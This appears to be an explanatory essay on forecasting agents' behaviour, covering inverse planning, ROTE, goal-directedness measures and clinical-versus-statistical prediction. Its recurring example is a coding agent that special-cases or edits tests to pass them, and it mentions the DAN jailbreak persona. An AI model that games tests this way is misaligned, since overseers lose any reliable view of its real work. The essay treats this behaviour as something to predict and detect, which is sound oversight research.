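A trait can therefore be either an account of why an agent acts or a summary of what it has done. If "cautious" means only that the coding agent has usually made backups before changing files, the label is a track-record model and has the same limits as any other. Andrews points out that traits are fairly stable within one kind of situation but not across situations. Someone who knows a colleague only from the office may misjudge how he would behave on a road trip. Likewise, an agent that looked cautious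 in repair tasks may not be cautious with a live database.

Thinking about reasons can even make forecasts worse. Andrews cites an experiment by Wilson and LaFleur (1995) in which students predicted whether they would act in a friendly way toward another student. Those who first considered their reasons were more confident in their predictions but less accurate. The students were predicting their own behaviour, so the result is only indirect evidence about forecasting others. But Andrews's explanation is that people settle on the first plausible set of reasons they think of, and an engineer reading a transcript could easily do the same.

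Her examples mostly concern familiar situations, where she says scripts and past patterns work best. Dennett's best example is an unprecedented event, in which the US Secretary of State announces that he is a paid agent of the KGB. No base rate exists, yet anyone can forecast that the President would consult the Cabinet and relieve him of his duties, that a news conference would follow, and that newspapers would print editorials about it. Some of these steps follow familiar scripts, but the observer can't tell which scripts apply without some idea of what the President would want.

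This is a good reason to use goals when behaviour is new, but it doesn't make the forecasts accurate. Andrews thinks people are poor at predicting behaviour in strange situations, such as how a new colleague would react to a mugger. *grokking the intentional stance*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, adds that an account of an agent's goals will carry over to new situations only if it closely matches what causes the behaviour. That requires further assumptions about how the agent works, and those that hold for people may fail for AI systems.

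### Inferring a goal from actions

Nobody can observe a goal directly, so forecasters have to infer it. Inverse planning does this with probabilities. A planner starts with a goal and works out what to do. Inverse planning starts with what the agent did and works out which goals would make those actions likely, using Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{goal}\mid\text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions}\mid\text{goal})\times P(\text{goal}).$$

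The prior, $P(\text{goal})$, is the probability the forecaster gives a goal before seeing the actions. The likelihood, $P(\text{actions}\mid\text{goal})$, is the probability that an agent with that goal would act as this one did. The symbol $\propto$ means "is proportional to", so the forecaster multiplies prior by likelihood for every goal, then divides each product by the sum of all the products.

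Suppose the engineers consider two possible goals for the coding agent, "do the task as asked" with a prior of 0.9 and "maximise the test score" with a prior of 0.1. In two runs, they see the agent open the test file before writing any code. They think the probability of this in each run is 0.2 under the first goal and 0.6 under the second. If the observations are independent given the goal, their probabilities multiply.

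| Goal | Prior | Likelihood of both openings | Product | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the task as asked | 0.9 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 0.036 | 50% |
| Maximise the test score | 0.1 | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | 0.036 | 50% |

The engineers want to know whether the agent will special-case the tests, which means writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers without solving the problem. They put the probability of this at 0.02 under the first goal and 0.5 under the second. The forecast averages over the goals:

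$$0.5\times 0.02 + 0.5\times 0.5 = 0.26.$$

Before the two observations, the same calculation would have given 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 7%. The forecast has almost quadrupled, even though the engineers have never seen the agent special-case a test. The observations would not have raised a base rate for special-casing.

The 26% forecast depends on the assumed likelihoods and prior. Careful programmers often read the tests first, and if an agent doing the task as asked would open the test file half the time, the forecast falls to about 9%. If the original likelihoods are right but the prior for maximising the score is 0.01, it falls to 6%. The observations also may not be independent. If both prompts mentioned the test file, the second opening adds little evidence, and counting the two as one observation gives 14%.

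The forecast also depends on which goals the engineers list, because Bayes' rule divides all the probability among them. An agent might open the tests to find out what the program is supposed to do. If the engineers haven't listed that goal, some of its probability will go to maximising the score. A longer log may not identify the agent's goal, since several sets of beliefs and goals can fit its behaviour in one environment.

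In the standard version of inverse planning, the likelihoods come from a planner and not from somebody's judgement. The planner calculates how useful each action $a$ would be for goal $g$ in situation $s$, written $U_g(a,s)$, and the forecaster assumes that better actions are more likely:

$$P(a\mid s,g)=\frac{e^{\beta U_g(a,s)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta U_g(a',s)}}.$$

The number $\beta$ sets how reliably the agent picks good actions. At $\beta = 0$ it chooses at random, and when $\beta$ is large it almost always takes the best action. This model works well for a robot crossing a room, because software can calculate the shortest path to each possible destination. No such calculation exists for the goal "do the task as asked". The engineers could instead instruct a similar agent to pursue each goal and count how often it opens the test file. This works only if an agent told to pursue a goal behaves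 like one that already has it.

### Writing programs instead of inferring goals

Calculating a plan for every possible goal is expensive, and some behaviour may not involve much planning. An observer who sees a pedestrian waiting at a crossing can predict the next few seconds without knowing where the pedestrian is going. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, built a forecaster on this idea. They call it ROTE, and it represents an agent as a short computer program. A language model writes the candidate programs, and Bayes' rule weights them:

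1. The language model receives the agent's observations and actions so far and writes about 30 Python programs that might have produced them.
2. Each program gets a prior equal to the probability that the language model assigned to its text.
3. ROTE multiplies that prior by the probability of the observed actions under the program. The programs are meant to be deterministic, so it allows for error by giving the action the program predicts a probability of $1-\varepsilon$ and dividing $\varepsilon$ equally among the others.
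4. It discards programs that fit very badly and asks for replacements. The remaining programs then vote on the next action, with votes weighted by their updated probabilities.

The weighting can quickly become decisive. With six possible actions and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, the predicted action has a probability of 0.9 and each of the others 0.02. Each action that one program predicts correctly and another does not therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the first program by 45.

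Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in two simulated environments. In the first, an agent moved around a small grid and could carry coloured blocks. The researchers wrote ten scripts for the agent, such as patrolling the walls or taking a green block to a corner, and later asked ten people to act out the same scripts without seeing the code. In the second, language models controlled a robot doing household chores, and the forecaster had to predict which of 19 tools, such as one for picking something up, the robot would use next.

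They compared ROTE with three alternatives. Behaviour cloning trains a forecaster, either a neural network fitted to 900 recordings of the ten grid scripts or a language model fine-tuned on the household data. AutoToM infers mental states by having a language model propose beliefs and goals and then applying inverse planning. Direct prompting shows a language model the situation and asks for the next action. The table gives the share of correct predictions for ROTE in its standard form and, for AutoToM and direct prompting, the best result among three language models.

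| Agent and forecast | ROTE | Direct prompting | AutoToM | Uniform guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agents, next ten moves | 48% | 34% | 20% | 17% |
| People, next ten moves | 30% | 18% | 16% | 17% |
| Household robot, next tool | 54% | 33% | 5% | 5% |

ROTE was also significantly more accurate than behaviour cloning in all three settings, even though the neural network had trained on hundreds of recordings of the same scripts.

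These results are weak evidence against forecasting from goals in general. AutoToM did little better than a uniform guess, and it got every prediction wrong with two of the three language models. That looks more like a method that failed to run properly than a fair test of mental-state inference. The language models were also small, with 8 to 16 billion parameters. A stronger model might propose better goals, but it might also write better programs.

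The comparison with people is more informative. In one study, 25 people each watched the first 20 moves of somebody else's game and predicted the next five. Another study used the same setup with the scripted agents. Jha and colleagues report that ROTE matched human accuracy at predicting people, and that its accuracy did not differ significantly from human accuracy on the scripted agents. Samples of this size can't establish that ROTE and people are equally good. The human predictors also had more information, because they first watched three other recordings of the same agent to learn how the game worked, while ROTE saw only the current one.

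Performance varied between tasks, which the average doesn't show. When predicting people, ROTE did better than human predictors on repetitive routines such as "move up if possible, otherwise down" and walking in an L shape. Human predictors did much better when the player was moving all the pink blocks to a corner. Andrews's critics would expect roughly this pattern, in which rules are enough to predict routines but predicting purposeful behaviour requires understanding the goal. However, human predictors also did better on the routine "patrol the grid clockwise", and Jha and colleagues say that the distinction between routine and purposeful behaviour doesn't account for all of the variation.

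One experiment tested whether ROTE's programs carried over to new surroundings. ROTE observed a scripted agent for 20 moves, then predicted the same agent's next ten moves on a different grid, without changing its programs or weights. It was less accurate than on the original grid but still more accurate than all three alternatives. A program can carry over because it contains conditions, such as "if there is a wall ahead, turn", that apply on any grid. The scripts stayed the same, though, so the test doesn't cover an agent that changes its behaviour in a new place.

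Accuracy also depended on how much freedom the language model had in writing the programs. Forcing it to describe the agent as a fixed set of states with rules for moving between them did little harm with the scripted agents, but cut accuracy for the household robot from 54% to 44%. Jha and colleagues suggest that inverse planning may suit open-ended tasks like the robot's better.

A ROTE program is an interpretive forecast because it proposes a decision rule, but the rule needn't mention a goal, and the language model can misunderstand the agent. In one published example, it summarised a patrolling agent's movements as random exploration. Such a mistake may do little harm in ROTE, because programs that fit the observed moves badly lose their influence on the forecast. An engineer who misreads a transcript gets no such correction unless they write down what their interpretation predicts and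 check it.

### Measuring what a goal adds to a forecast

Dennett's lectern raises the problem of how to tell whether attributing a goal has improved a forecast or only redescribed the behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn his test into a number. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is the improvement in prediction from assuming that an agent pursues a given goal, compared with assuming that it acts at random. For a single decision among $K$ actions,

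$$\text{MEG}=\max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log P_\beta(a\mid s,g)-\log\frac{1}{K}\right].$$

$P_\beta$ is the same formula that inverse planning used to turn usefulness into probability, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over what the agent actually does. Taking the maximum over $\beta$ lets an agent count as goal-directed even if it isn't very good at reaching its goal.

Their example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. Suppose it goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. With the best-fitting $\beta$, the model also predicts 80%, so the average log probability of the mouse's moves is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or −0.50 with natural logarithms. A random guess gets log 0.5, or −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

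Doubling all the values in the utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, leaves the score unchanged. An agent that cannot affect an outcome scores zero for pursuing it. An observer can estimate the score by averaging over logged runs, without access to the agent's inner workings. Oddly, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it, because $\beta$ can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues mention that giving such scores a minus sign would fix this.

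The baseline is a bigger problem for choosing between forecasting methods, because MEG compares the goal with random choice, which is easy to beat. A track-record model that counts how often the mouse went toward the cheese would also predict 80% and get the same score of −0.50. So the cheese goal improves on chance by 0.19 but does not improve on the mouse's record. The two methods would differ if the cheese were placed behind the mouse for the first time, because a table of left and right moves has no entry for turning around, while the goal still implies a forecast. To measure what interpretation adds, an engineer would replace the random baseline with a track-record model, then score that model and the goal-based one on situations neither has seen.

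The score also depends on how the observer describes the situation. If a lectern has only one possible action, its maximum score is log 1, or zero, as Dennett would want. If the observer lists "stay" and "move" as options and attributes to the lectern the goal of staying, it scores 0.69, the same as the perfect mouse.

When the goal is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues search a set of possible utility functions for the one that best fits the agent's behaviour. As with any fitted model, the engineers would then have to test the chosen goal on new runs.

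*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that such scores can't measure goal-directedness objectively, because they reflect only the fit between a formal model and the system. It recommends studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations. Dennett considered a similar worry in 1981 and replied that an observer can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but that how well the stance predicts is an objective fact. A forecaster mostly doesn't need to settle this dispute. If an attributed goal keeps predicting behaviour better than the agent's track record does, it's worth using even if an observer with a different formal model would describe the agent differently.

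### Forecasting language models from what people would do

Language models learned from text written by people, so an observer might also make an interpretive forecast by predicting what a person would do in the model's place and assuming that the model will do the same.

*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) tests forecasts of this kind on an earlier experiment, in which Ben-Zion and colleagues gave GPT-4 a 20-item anxiety questionnaire. GPT-4's score started in the low range, rose to the high range after it read accounts of traumatic events such as a car accident, and fell partway back after a relaxation text. Schulz and Scheuber gave the same texts to three models from developers other than OpenAI (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B) and asked what a person who had read them would score.

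All three forecasters predicted the direction and approximate size of both the rise and the fall, but not the scores for individual texts. They also missed a fall after a vacuum-cleaner manual used as a neutral control, though that fall didn't reappear when Schulz and Scheuber reran the experiment. In the new runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5's actual score fell further after the relaxation texts than any forecaster had predicted, and this held across repeated runs.

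The forecasters predicted two differences between average questionnaire scores. They did not predict any action, such as whether an "anxious" model would abandon a task. Ben-Zion and colleagues had also published their results in 2025, before this test. The forecasters said they didn't know the study, but a language model's denial is only weak evidence that it hasn't seen the results.

Schulz and Scheuber mainly wanted to know whether GPT-4 was in a state like anxiety. They conclude that the experiment can't settle this, because a model that merely continued the text as a human writer would should give the same answers. For forecasting, this matters less as long as the new case resembles the old ones, and more when the two explanations imply different behaviour. Wekenborg and colleagues induced states such as sadness in several language models and found that a mindfulness text lowered the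 models' ratings of those states. The text also cut the ratings by more than half in models that had no distress to relieve, where somebody who took the effect as relief from distress would expect little change.

A forecaster can also start from a character instead of a typical person. Schulz and Scheuber describe a reasoning model that researchers rewarded for giving incorrect advice. After this training, its visible reasoning more often mentioned characters such as DAN, a persona users invented to get models to ignore their safety rules. If the training strengthened such a character, an observer who knew the character could forecast misbehaviour far from the topics of the training. To check such an explanation, Schulz and Scheuber propose telling a copy of the model without this training to play the character and seeing whether it behaves like the trained one. Another check is to suppress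 the pattern inside the trained model that corresponds to the character and see whether the behaviour disappears.

Few studies that explain a machine's behaviour in human terms have ruled out other explanations. Schulz and Scheuber reviewed 43 studies that described machines in psychiatric terms or induced a comparable state in them, and none had ruled out that the machine was extrapolating from its training text. Some of the labels concern actions, as when researchers called chatbots addicted after letting them choose their own bets on a losing slot machine. The chatbot may have been chasing its losses, as a human gambler might, or its instructions may have hinted at hidden patterns in the slot machine, so that it kept betting to find them. The two explanations give similar forecasts for the next bet but opposite ones for a run without the hint, so a researcher could test them by removing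 it.

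## Experts, perspective-taking and formulas in predicting people

Researchers have tested interpretive forecasts about people against formulas since at least the 1940s. In the usual study, a clinician, such as a psychologist or doctor, forecasts something about each person in a group. The researchers use a formula to forecast the same thing, then compare both forecasts with what happened. The forecasters in this literature are all people or statistical formulas, not language models.

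These studies don't perfectly separate understanding a person from modelling their track record. A clinician may use remembered base rates as well as an understanding of the patient, and a formula may include a clinician's ratings. But a clinician who forms a view of a patient's character from a case history is doing much the same job as an engineer who reads an agent's transcripts.

### Seventy years of comparisons

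In 1954, Meehl reviewed between 16 and 20 comparisons of clinicians' predictions with those of a formula, and the formula roughly equalled or beat the clinician in all but one. By 1996, Grove and Meehl had 136 comparisons, on subjects from medical diagnosis to parole violation. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64, the clinician in 8, and the other 64 were close to ties. Grove and Meehl found nothing in common among the clinicians' 8 wins. They suspected that these wins were due to chance, helped by the extra information that clinicians often had.

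Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, put the average advantage of formulas at about 10%. Depending on the analysis, formulas clearly did better in 33% to 47% of the studies and clinicians in 6% to 16%. Aegisdottir and colleagues (2006) looked only at mental-health practitioners, finding 67 studies spanning 56 years. In the most rigorous studies, the formulas' advantage was 13%.

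The 13% is a relative figure for a gap of only about 0.12 standard deviations. Psychologists normally convert a gap of that size into 53 correct forecasts in 100 for the formula and 47 for the clinician, and 53 is 13% more than 47. So clinicians usually lose by a small margin, but they rarely win. When the two tie, the formula is still the better choice in practice, because running it on another case takes almost no effort.

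The gap seems to be wider in hiring. Kuncel and colleagues (2013) compared ways of combining information about job applicants, such as test scores and interview ratings. Forecasts correlated 0.44 with later job performance when a formula combined the information and 0.28 when experts did.

Doctors and formulas are more evenly matched in medical diagnosis. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) compared doctors with rules that sort patients into those who probably have a disease and those who probably don't. In 36 of 46 comparisons, the rules and the doctors missed a similar proportion of cases. The rules missed fewer cases in 2 comparisons, but only by labelling more healthy people as ill, and missed more in 8.

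The older evidence on predicting violence and reoffending was weaker than commonly believed. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues examined nine systematic reviews and found that none had directly compared risk assessment tools with unstructured judgement. Two thirds of the underlying studies dated from the 1980s or earlier, and 89% had serious flaws. Many treated a legal or administrative decision as if it were an expert's forecast.

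The same group then preregistered a review of direct comparisons only. *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025) covered 31 such studies, with 45,673 judgements in total. The tools predicted violent offences, sexual offences and offending in general more accurately than unstructured judgements did, and allowing for study quality didn't change this.

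### What the experts had to work with

Clinicians have complained about these contests from early on. The psychologist Robert Holt argued in 1958 that researchers were asking clinicians to forecast outcomes they had never studied, using material they hadn't chosen.

Clinicians usually had more information than the formula. Some of it may have hurt their accuracy, since Grove, Zald and colleagues found that clinicians did worse relative to the formula when the data included a clinical interview.

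Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, describe a study in Pennsylvania, where an interviewer met each prisoner due for a parole decision. The interviewers' overall ratings correlated only 0.06 with whether the parolee got into trouble in the following year. A formula using three facts from the file (the type of offence, the number of convictions and the number of prison rules broken) correlated 0.22. Among parolees convicted of new crimes, the interviewers' ratings of how dangerous they were correlated 0.27 with the seriousness of the crime, while past heroin use alone correlated 0.45.

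This comparison is a little unfair to the interviewers, because it covers only the prisoners the board released. If the board did not release those who alarmed the interviewers most, some of the interviewers' best forecasts are missing from the data. Engineers who stop every run that a reader flags will have the same trouble judging the reader's accuracy.

Holt's complaint is stronger about gathering information, because in ordinary work an expert can ask another question or order another test, which a formula can't do. Kuncel and colleagues report that earlier reviews support Dawes's view that people are better at finding information than at combining it. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, a 2023 review, adds that several scholars have proposed dividing the work between people and models accordingly.

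### Why the formula usually wins

An equation that psychologists derived in the 1960s separates the ways in which an expert can lose accuracy. Take a set of cases described by numerical cues, such as test scores. Fit one linear formula to the actual outcomes and another to the expert's forecasts. The correlation between the expert's forecasts and the outcomes, $r_a$, is then

$$r_a = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}.$$

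- $R_e$ is how well the formula fitted to outcomes predicts them, which is the best that any linear use of the cues can do.
- $G$ is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. It is high if the expert gives the cues roughly the right relative weights.
- $R_s$ is how closely the expert's forecasts follow the formula fitted to them, and so measures consistency.
- $C$ is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is positive if the expert notices something useful that a linear formula misses.

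Suppose $R_e$ is 0.5, $G$ is 0.8, $R_s$ is 0.7 and $C$ is zero. The best formula scores 0.5. Poor weights reduce the expert's score to 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, and inconsistency reduces it further to 0.40 × 0.7 = 0.28.

Replacing the expert with the formula fitted to the expert's own forecasts would also give 0.40. That formula copies the expert's weights, including the bad ones, but applies them the same way to every case. The expert may weigh the same evidence differently when tired, or after an unusual case that morning.

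In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg tested this on 29 clinicians. They had used 11 test scores to judge whether each of 861 patients was neurotic or psychotic. These were the same patients and scores as in Dawes's comparison of equal and fitted weights. Goldberg fitted a model to each clinician's judgements without using the actual diagnoses. On average, the clinicians' judgements had a correlation of 0.28 with the actual diagnoses, and their models' predictions had a correlation of 0.31. Most of the clinicians did worse than their own model.

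A gain of 0.03 is small. Weights fitted to the diagnoses reached 0.46 on new patients, so these clinicians lost much more by weighting the scores badly than by being inconsistent. Dawes reports that random weights with the correct signs averaged 0.30, and that equal weights did better still. A model of a clinician therefore gets little of its accuracy from the clinician's particular weights.

Replacing judges with models of their own judgments doesn't always improve accuracy. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (2016) brings together many tests like Goldberg's. For four clinical psychologists rating how well patients controlled their emotions and impulses, accuracy rose by 0.12 when a model replaced them. It fell by 0.05 for 40 general practitioners deciding whether to prescribe an antidepressant, and by as much as 0.17 for clinicians estimating people's IQ from summaries of inkblot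 tests. Accuracy can fall because the judges' departures from their own formula contained useful information, but chance could also explain the falls in the last two studies, which had only 20 or 30 cases. In the worked example, raising $C$ from zero to 0.3 would lift the expert's accuracy from 0.28 to 0.47, above the model's 0.40. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann found that models of judges look more successful after a correction for measurement error.

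Good weights come from feedback, and getting more of it may be the formula's biggest advantage. A regression uses the outcome of every case in its training data. A clinician may see a patient once and never hear what happened, and an interviewer who advises against parole can't find out what the prisoner would have done if released. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* combined 75 studies of 4,607 clinicians and found that training and experience improved accuracy by only about 0.12 standard deviations. Years of practice ought to have helped more if they had provided clear feedback.

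### More reading and more confidence

In an experiment published in 1965, Stuart Oskamp tested whether people forecast somebody's behaviour better after reading more about them. Scott Plous describes the experiment in his textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*. Oskamp gave 8 clinical psychologists, 18 psychology graduate students and 6 undergraduates a case study of Joseph Kidd, a 29-year-old man with a history of "adolescent maladjustment". They read it in four parts. From the first, they learned little more than that Kidd was a war veteran who worked as a business assistant. The others covered his childhood, his education, and his army service and later life.

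After each part, the readers answered the same 25 questions about Kidd's attitudes and behaviour and said how likely they were to be right. Each question had five possible answers, so guessing would have got 20% right. After the first part, the readers got 26% right and expected 33%. After the fourth, they got 28% right and expected 53%.

All 32 readers had the same case, so we can't tell from the experiment how often this happens. Kidd may have been unusually hard to judge. The questions also had fixed answers taken from his life, and none was about what he would do next. Still, the three further instalments barely helped the readers answer the questions, and the readers didn't realise this.

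Confidence is a weak guide to accuracy, but it's better than nothing for ranking forecasts. *A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making* found a correlation of 0.15 between confidence and accuracy across 36 studies and 1,485 clinicians. This is compatible with Oskamp's result, because forecasters can be slightly more accurate when they feel surer and still be far too sure on average.

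Engineers could run Oskamp's experiment on the people who read their agent's logs. They would ask for forecasts after one, ten and fifty transcripts, and score all three. If the later forecasts were more extreme but no more accurate, the extra reading would have made them worse.

### The broken leg

Meehl himself gave the best-known argument for overriding a formula. Suppose an equation gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and we then learn that he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would disregard the equation, because it has no term for broken legs. It probably never will, because too few professors in the data have had one.

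The broken-leg example works because the fact is easy to verify and almost settles the outcome, with little need to understand the professor's personality. For the coding agent, the equivalent would be learning that somebody made the test folder read-only this morning. A frustrated tone in the agent's writing is a different kind of evidence, because people can disagree about whether it's there, and agents that sound frustrated may often leave the tests alone.

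Dawes, Faust and Meehl argued in a 1989 article that clinicians who are free to override a formula find too many exceptions. Suppose a formula makes yes-or-no forecasts for 100 runs of an agent and gets 75 right, and a person then reverses 20 of the forecasts. If the formula is as accurate on those 20 as on the rest, it was right about 15 of them, so the reversals correct 5 errors and introduce 15, and accuracy falls to 65%. Overriding improves accuracy only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases the person picks.

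The engineers can check whether overriding the formula improves their forecasts by recording each override alongside the formula's forecast and later comparing both with what happened. If the same kind of broken-leg case keeps recurring, they can add it to the formula as a feature. A formula can't include kinds that haven't come up before, so a forecaster who relies on one still needs someone to watch for them.

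### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman documented errors of judgement, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and nurses who made good decisions very quickly. In 2009 they wrote a joint paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, to find out where they disagreed, and found that they agreed on most things. They concluded that intuition deserves trust if the environment contains reliable cues to what will happen and the expert has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Experienced fire commanders meet both conditions, but stock pickers and long-range political forecasters don't, however confident they feel.

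These conditions may explain some of the differences between fields. A doctor who suspects a fracture sees the X-ray within the hour, whereas a parole interviewer may wait years to learn whether a prediction was right, and never find out for people who stay in prison. Kahneman and Klein also expect formulas to do especially well where the cues are weak, because formulas apply weak cues more consistently than people do.

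An exchange about predicting crime shows how much feedback can matter. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, tested COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use. They recruited 400 people online and gave each one short descriptions of 50 defendants from a set of 1,000 in Broward County, Florida. The descriptions gave sex, age and criminal record, and the participants predicted whether each defendant would be arrested again within two years.

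The average participant was right about 62% of the time, COMPAS 65%, and a majority vote of the 20 people who judged each defendant 67%. Strictly, only amateurs voting in groups matched the software, though many people took the result to apply to amateurs in general. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* points out that most of Meehl's evidence concerned individual forecasters. Combining several people's forecasts removes some of the inconsistency that makes individuals less accurate. Dressel and Farid also found that a formula with only two inputs, age and number of previous convictions, did about as well as COMPAS, so their study weakens the case for an elaborate formula as much as it supports human judgement.

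Their participants learned after each answer whether they had been right, an advantage that judges don't have at the end of a bail hearing. Lin, Jung, Goel and Skeem (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the study under similar conditions and got nearly the same result. When they varied the conditions, algorithms beat people in the three other datasets they examined, and the gap was especially wide when participants got no feedback. Algorithms also won when the descriptions listed more risk factors. This fits Oskamp's finding, since people didn't make good use of the extra information.

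Some of the reported gaps need careful interpretation. In one comparison, which involved predicting whether defendants would be arrested for a new violent crime, the algorithm was right nearly 90% of the time and people without feedback about 60%. But only about 11% of the defendants were arrested for such a crime, so always answering "no" would have been right 89% of the time. Participants without feedback couldn't know how rare these arrests were, and they predicted them far too often. Feedback probably helped people largely by teaching them the base rate. If so, giving people the base rate at the start might have much of the same effect.

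### Predicting against the base rate

Even people who could work out a base rate will depart from it when they think they know somebody. *The overconfidence effect in social prediction* (Dunning, Griffin and colleagues, 1990) reports five studies in which people predicted how a particular peer would respond to various situations. Each situation had two possible responses, and people gave a probability for each prediction. Some students predicted the responses of their roommate, and others those of a student they had just met and interviewed. The peer supplied the correct answers.

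Forecasters were overconfident about both roommates and strangers. Plous reports that their confidence exceeded their accuracy by 10 to 15 percentage points in this work and a companion paper. They were most overconfident when they predicted a response that most students didn't give.

By Bayes' rule, predicting that someone will act differently from most people requires strong evidence. Suppose 80% of students would lend a classmate their lecture notes, and a forecaster predicts that Anna would refuse. The odds start at four to one against refusal. To make refusal even as likely as lending, what the forecaster knows about Anna must be four times as common among students who refuse as among those who lend. To justify 80% confidence in refusal, it must be sixteen times as common, and a short interview seldom provides evidence that strong.

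The reader of transcripts who found 20 of 100 runs alarming made this mistake. When an agent edits tests in 10% of its runs, a forecast of 80% requires evidence that is 36 times as common in runs with an edit as in runs without one. The reader found 5 of the 10 runs with an edit alarming, and 15 of the 90 without one, so alarm was only three times as common in runs with an edit. That was enough to raise the forecast only from 10% to 25%.

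### Imagining a perspective and asking for it

A common piece of advice is to put yourself in the other person's shoes. In *Perspective Mistaking* (2018), Eyal, Steffel and Epley first asked 336 online workers whether this would help in tests of how well people read others. About 68% expected it to improve accuracy, 16% expected it to reduce it, and 16% expected no difference.

They then ran 25 experiments in which participants judged emotions from faces or postures, told real smiles from fake ones, spotted lies, or predicted their partner's taste in films, jokes and activities. One group simply did the task, while another was instructed to adopt the other person's point of view. The instructed group tried harder and relied less on their own outlook, and in some experiments they were also more confident. But they weren't consistently more accurate, and overall they were, if anything, slightly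 less so.

Relying on your own outlook can be a good way to predict someone who is like you. Eyal and colleagues cite a 1987 study in which married people would have predicted each other's preferences better by assuming that their spouse shared all of theirs. Spouses tend to be alike, so a person's own preferences work rather like a base rate with a sample of one. Someone who replaces that information with a guess about the other person's mind can easily do worse.

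This also casts doubt on some earlier evidence for perspective-taking. Researchers often studied groups whose views they already knew to be far apart, such as buyers and sellers or Republicans and Democrats. In such cases, any instruction that makes people assume a bigger difference will improve their accuracy, even if it gives them no insight. To show insight, forecasters have to identify which issues two people disagree on and which they agree on.

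In the last experiment, one group got to talk to the other person, and the new information improved their accuracy. *Through a looking glass darkly* (2019), a review by Epley and Eyal, recommends asking people directly as the most widely effective method. It adds that people seem largely unable to tell when they are using a method that works.

Experiencing the other person's situation can help too. In the five experiments of *Inferring Perspective Versus Getting Perspective* (2017), people predicted a stranger's emotional reactions to 50 pictures, either by watching the stranger's face or by looking at the same pictures themselves. Those who looked at the pictures predicted substantially more accurately, but people underestimated how much this would help. It works because most people react to pictures in similar ways, and an engineer can't be sure that a coding agent would react to a situation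 as they would.

Most of these tests concern feelings, tastes and opinions. Actions are harder to ask about, because people may hide their intentions, or sincerely expect to do something and then not do it. The results also don't rule out that a skilled interpreter with a good theory of a person could beat a simple rule. But they do show that telling people to imagine harder, without giving them new facts, is a poor way to turn them into skilled interpreters.

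### Acting out a conflict

Perspective-taking seems ideal for forecasting what the parties to a conflict will decide, because the cases are often unusual and the decisions depend heavily on what each side wants and expects of the other.

In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, Green (2002) collected six real conflicts that participants were unlikely to recognise. The conflicts included a nurses' strike over pay, a dispute between American football players and team owners over how to split revenue, and a British Steel investment decision on which managers had competing interests. Participants read a description of a conflict and forecast the decision. Some used unaided judgement, and others were experts in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices.

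Another group acted out the conflict, using a method Armstrong (2001) describes in *Role Playing*. The organiser assigns each person a role, preferably to someone who resembles the real party in some respects, and has them read about the role before they read about the situation. The players then meet, argue and negotiate as the parties would, and their decision becomes the forecast.

In *Role thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2009) later tested the simpler method of imagining each party's position without acting it out. They used nine conflicts and two groups of forecasters: naval postgraduate students, whom they counted as experts, and second-year students on an organisational behaviour course.

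| Method | Conflicts | Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided judgement | 6 | 207 | 28% |
| Game theorists | 6 | 99 | 37% |
| Acting out the roles | 6 | 158 | 64% |
| Imagining the roles, naval postgraduates | 9 | 101 | 31% |
| Imagining the roles, second-year students | 9 | 107 | 33% |
| Acting out the roles | 9 | not given | 60% |

Guessing would have been right 28% of the time in the nine conflicts, so imagining the roles was barely more accurate than guessing, even for the experts. Acting out the roles roughly doubled the accuracy, although the players were novices.

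Game theorists could object that Green's conflicts didn't suit them. In a 2005 follow-up, Green added three conflicts of kinds that game theorists said they preferred. The game theorists did better than before, but across all eight conflicts they were right 31% of the time, compared with 32% for students using their own judgement and 62% for role-players.

Green and Armstrong think the interaction makes the difference. A strike may end in a way neither side wanted, after a series of offers and reactions that one person can't work through in their head. In a role-play, the two groups produce that series by reacting to each other. If people predict others by mental simulation, these results suggest that one person can't easily simulate several parties at once.

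Green also describes how Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, tried to predict how its rivals would behave in a new market. Its executives played the managers of the rival firms in a series of trading simulations. They disliked the result and ignored it because it contradicted their beliefs about how the market should and would work. A manager later told Green that the simulations had correctly predicted what happened. This is one manager's recollection, but the executives' reaction shows that people may reject a forecast that doesn't match their understanding, even when their own simulation produced it.

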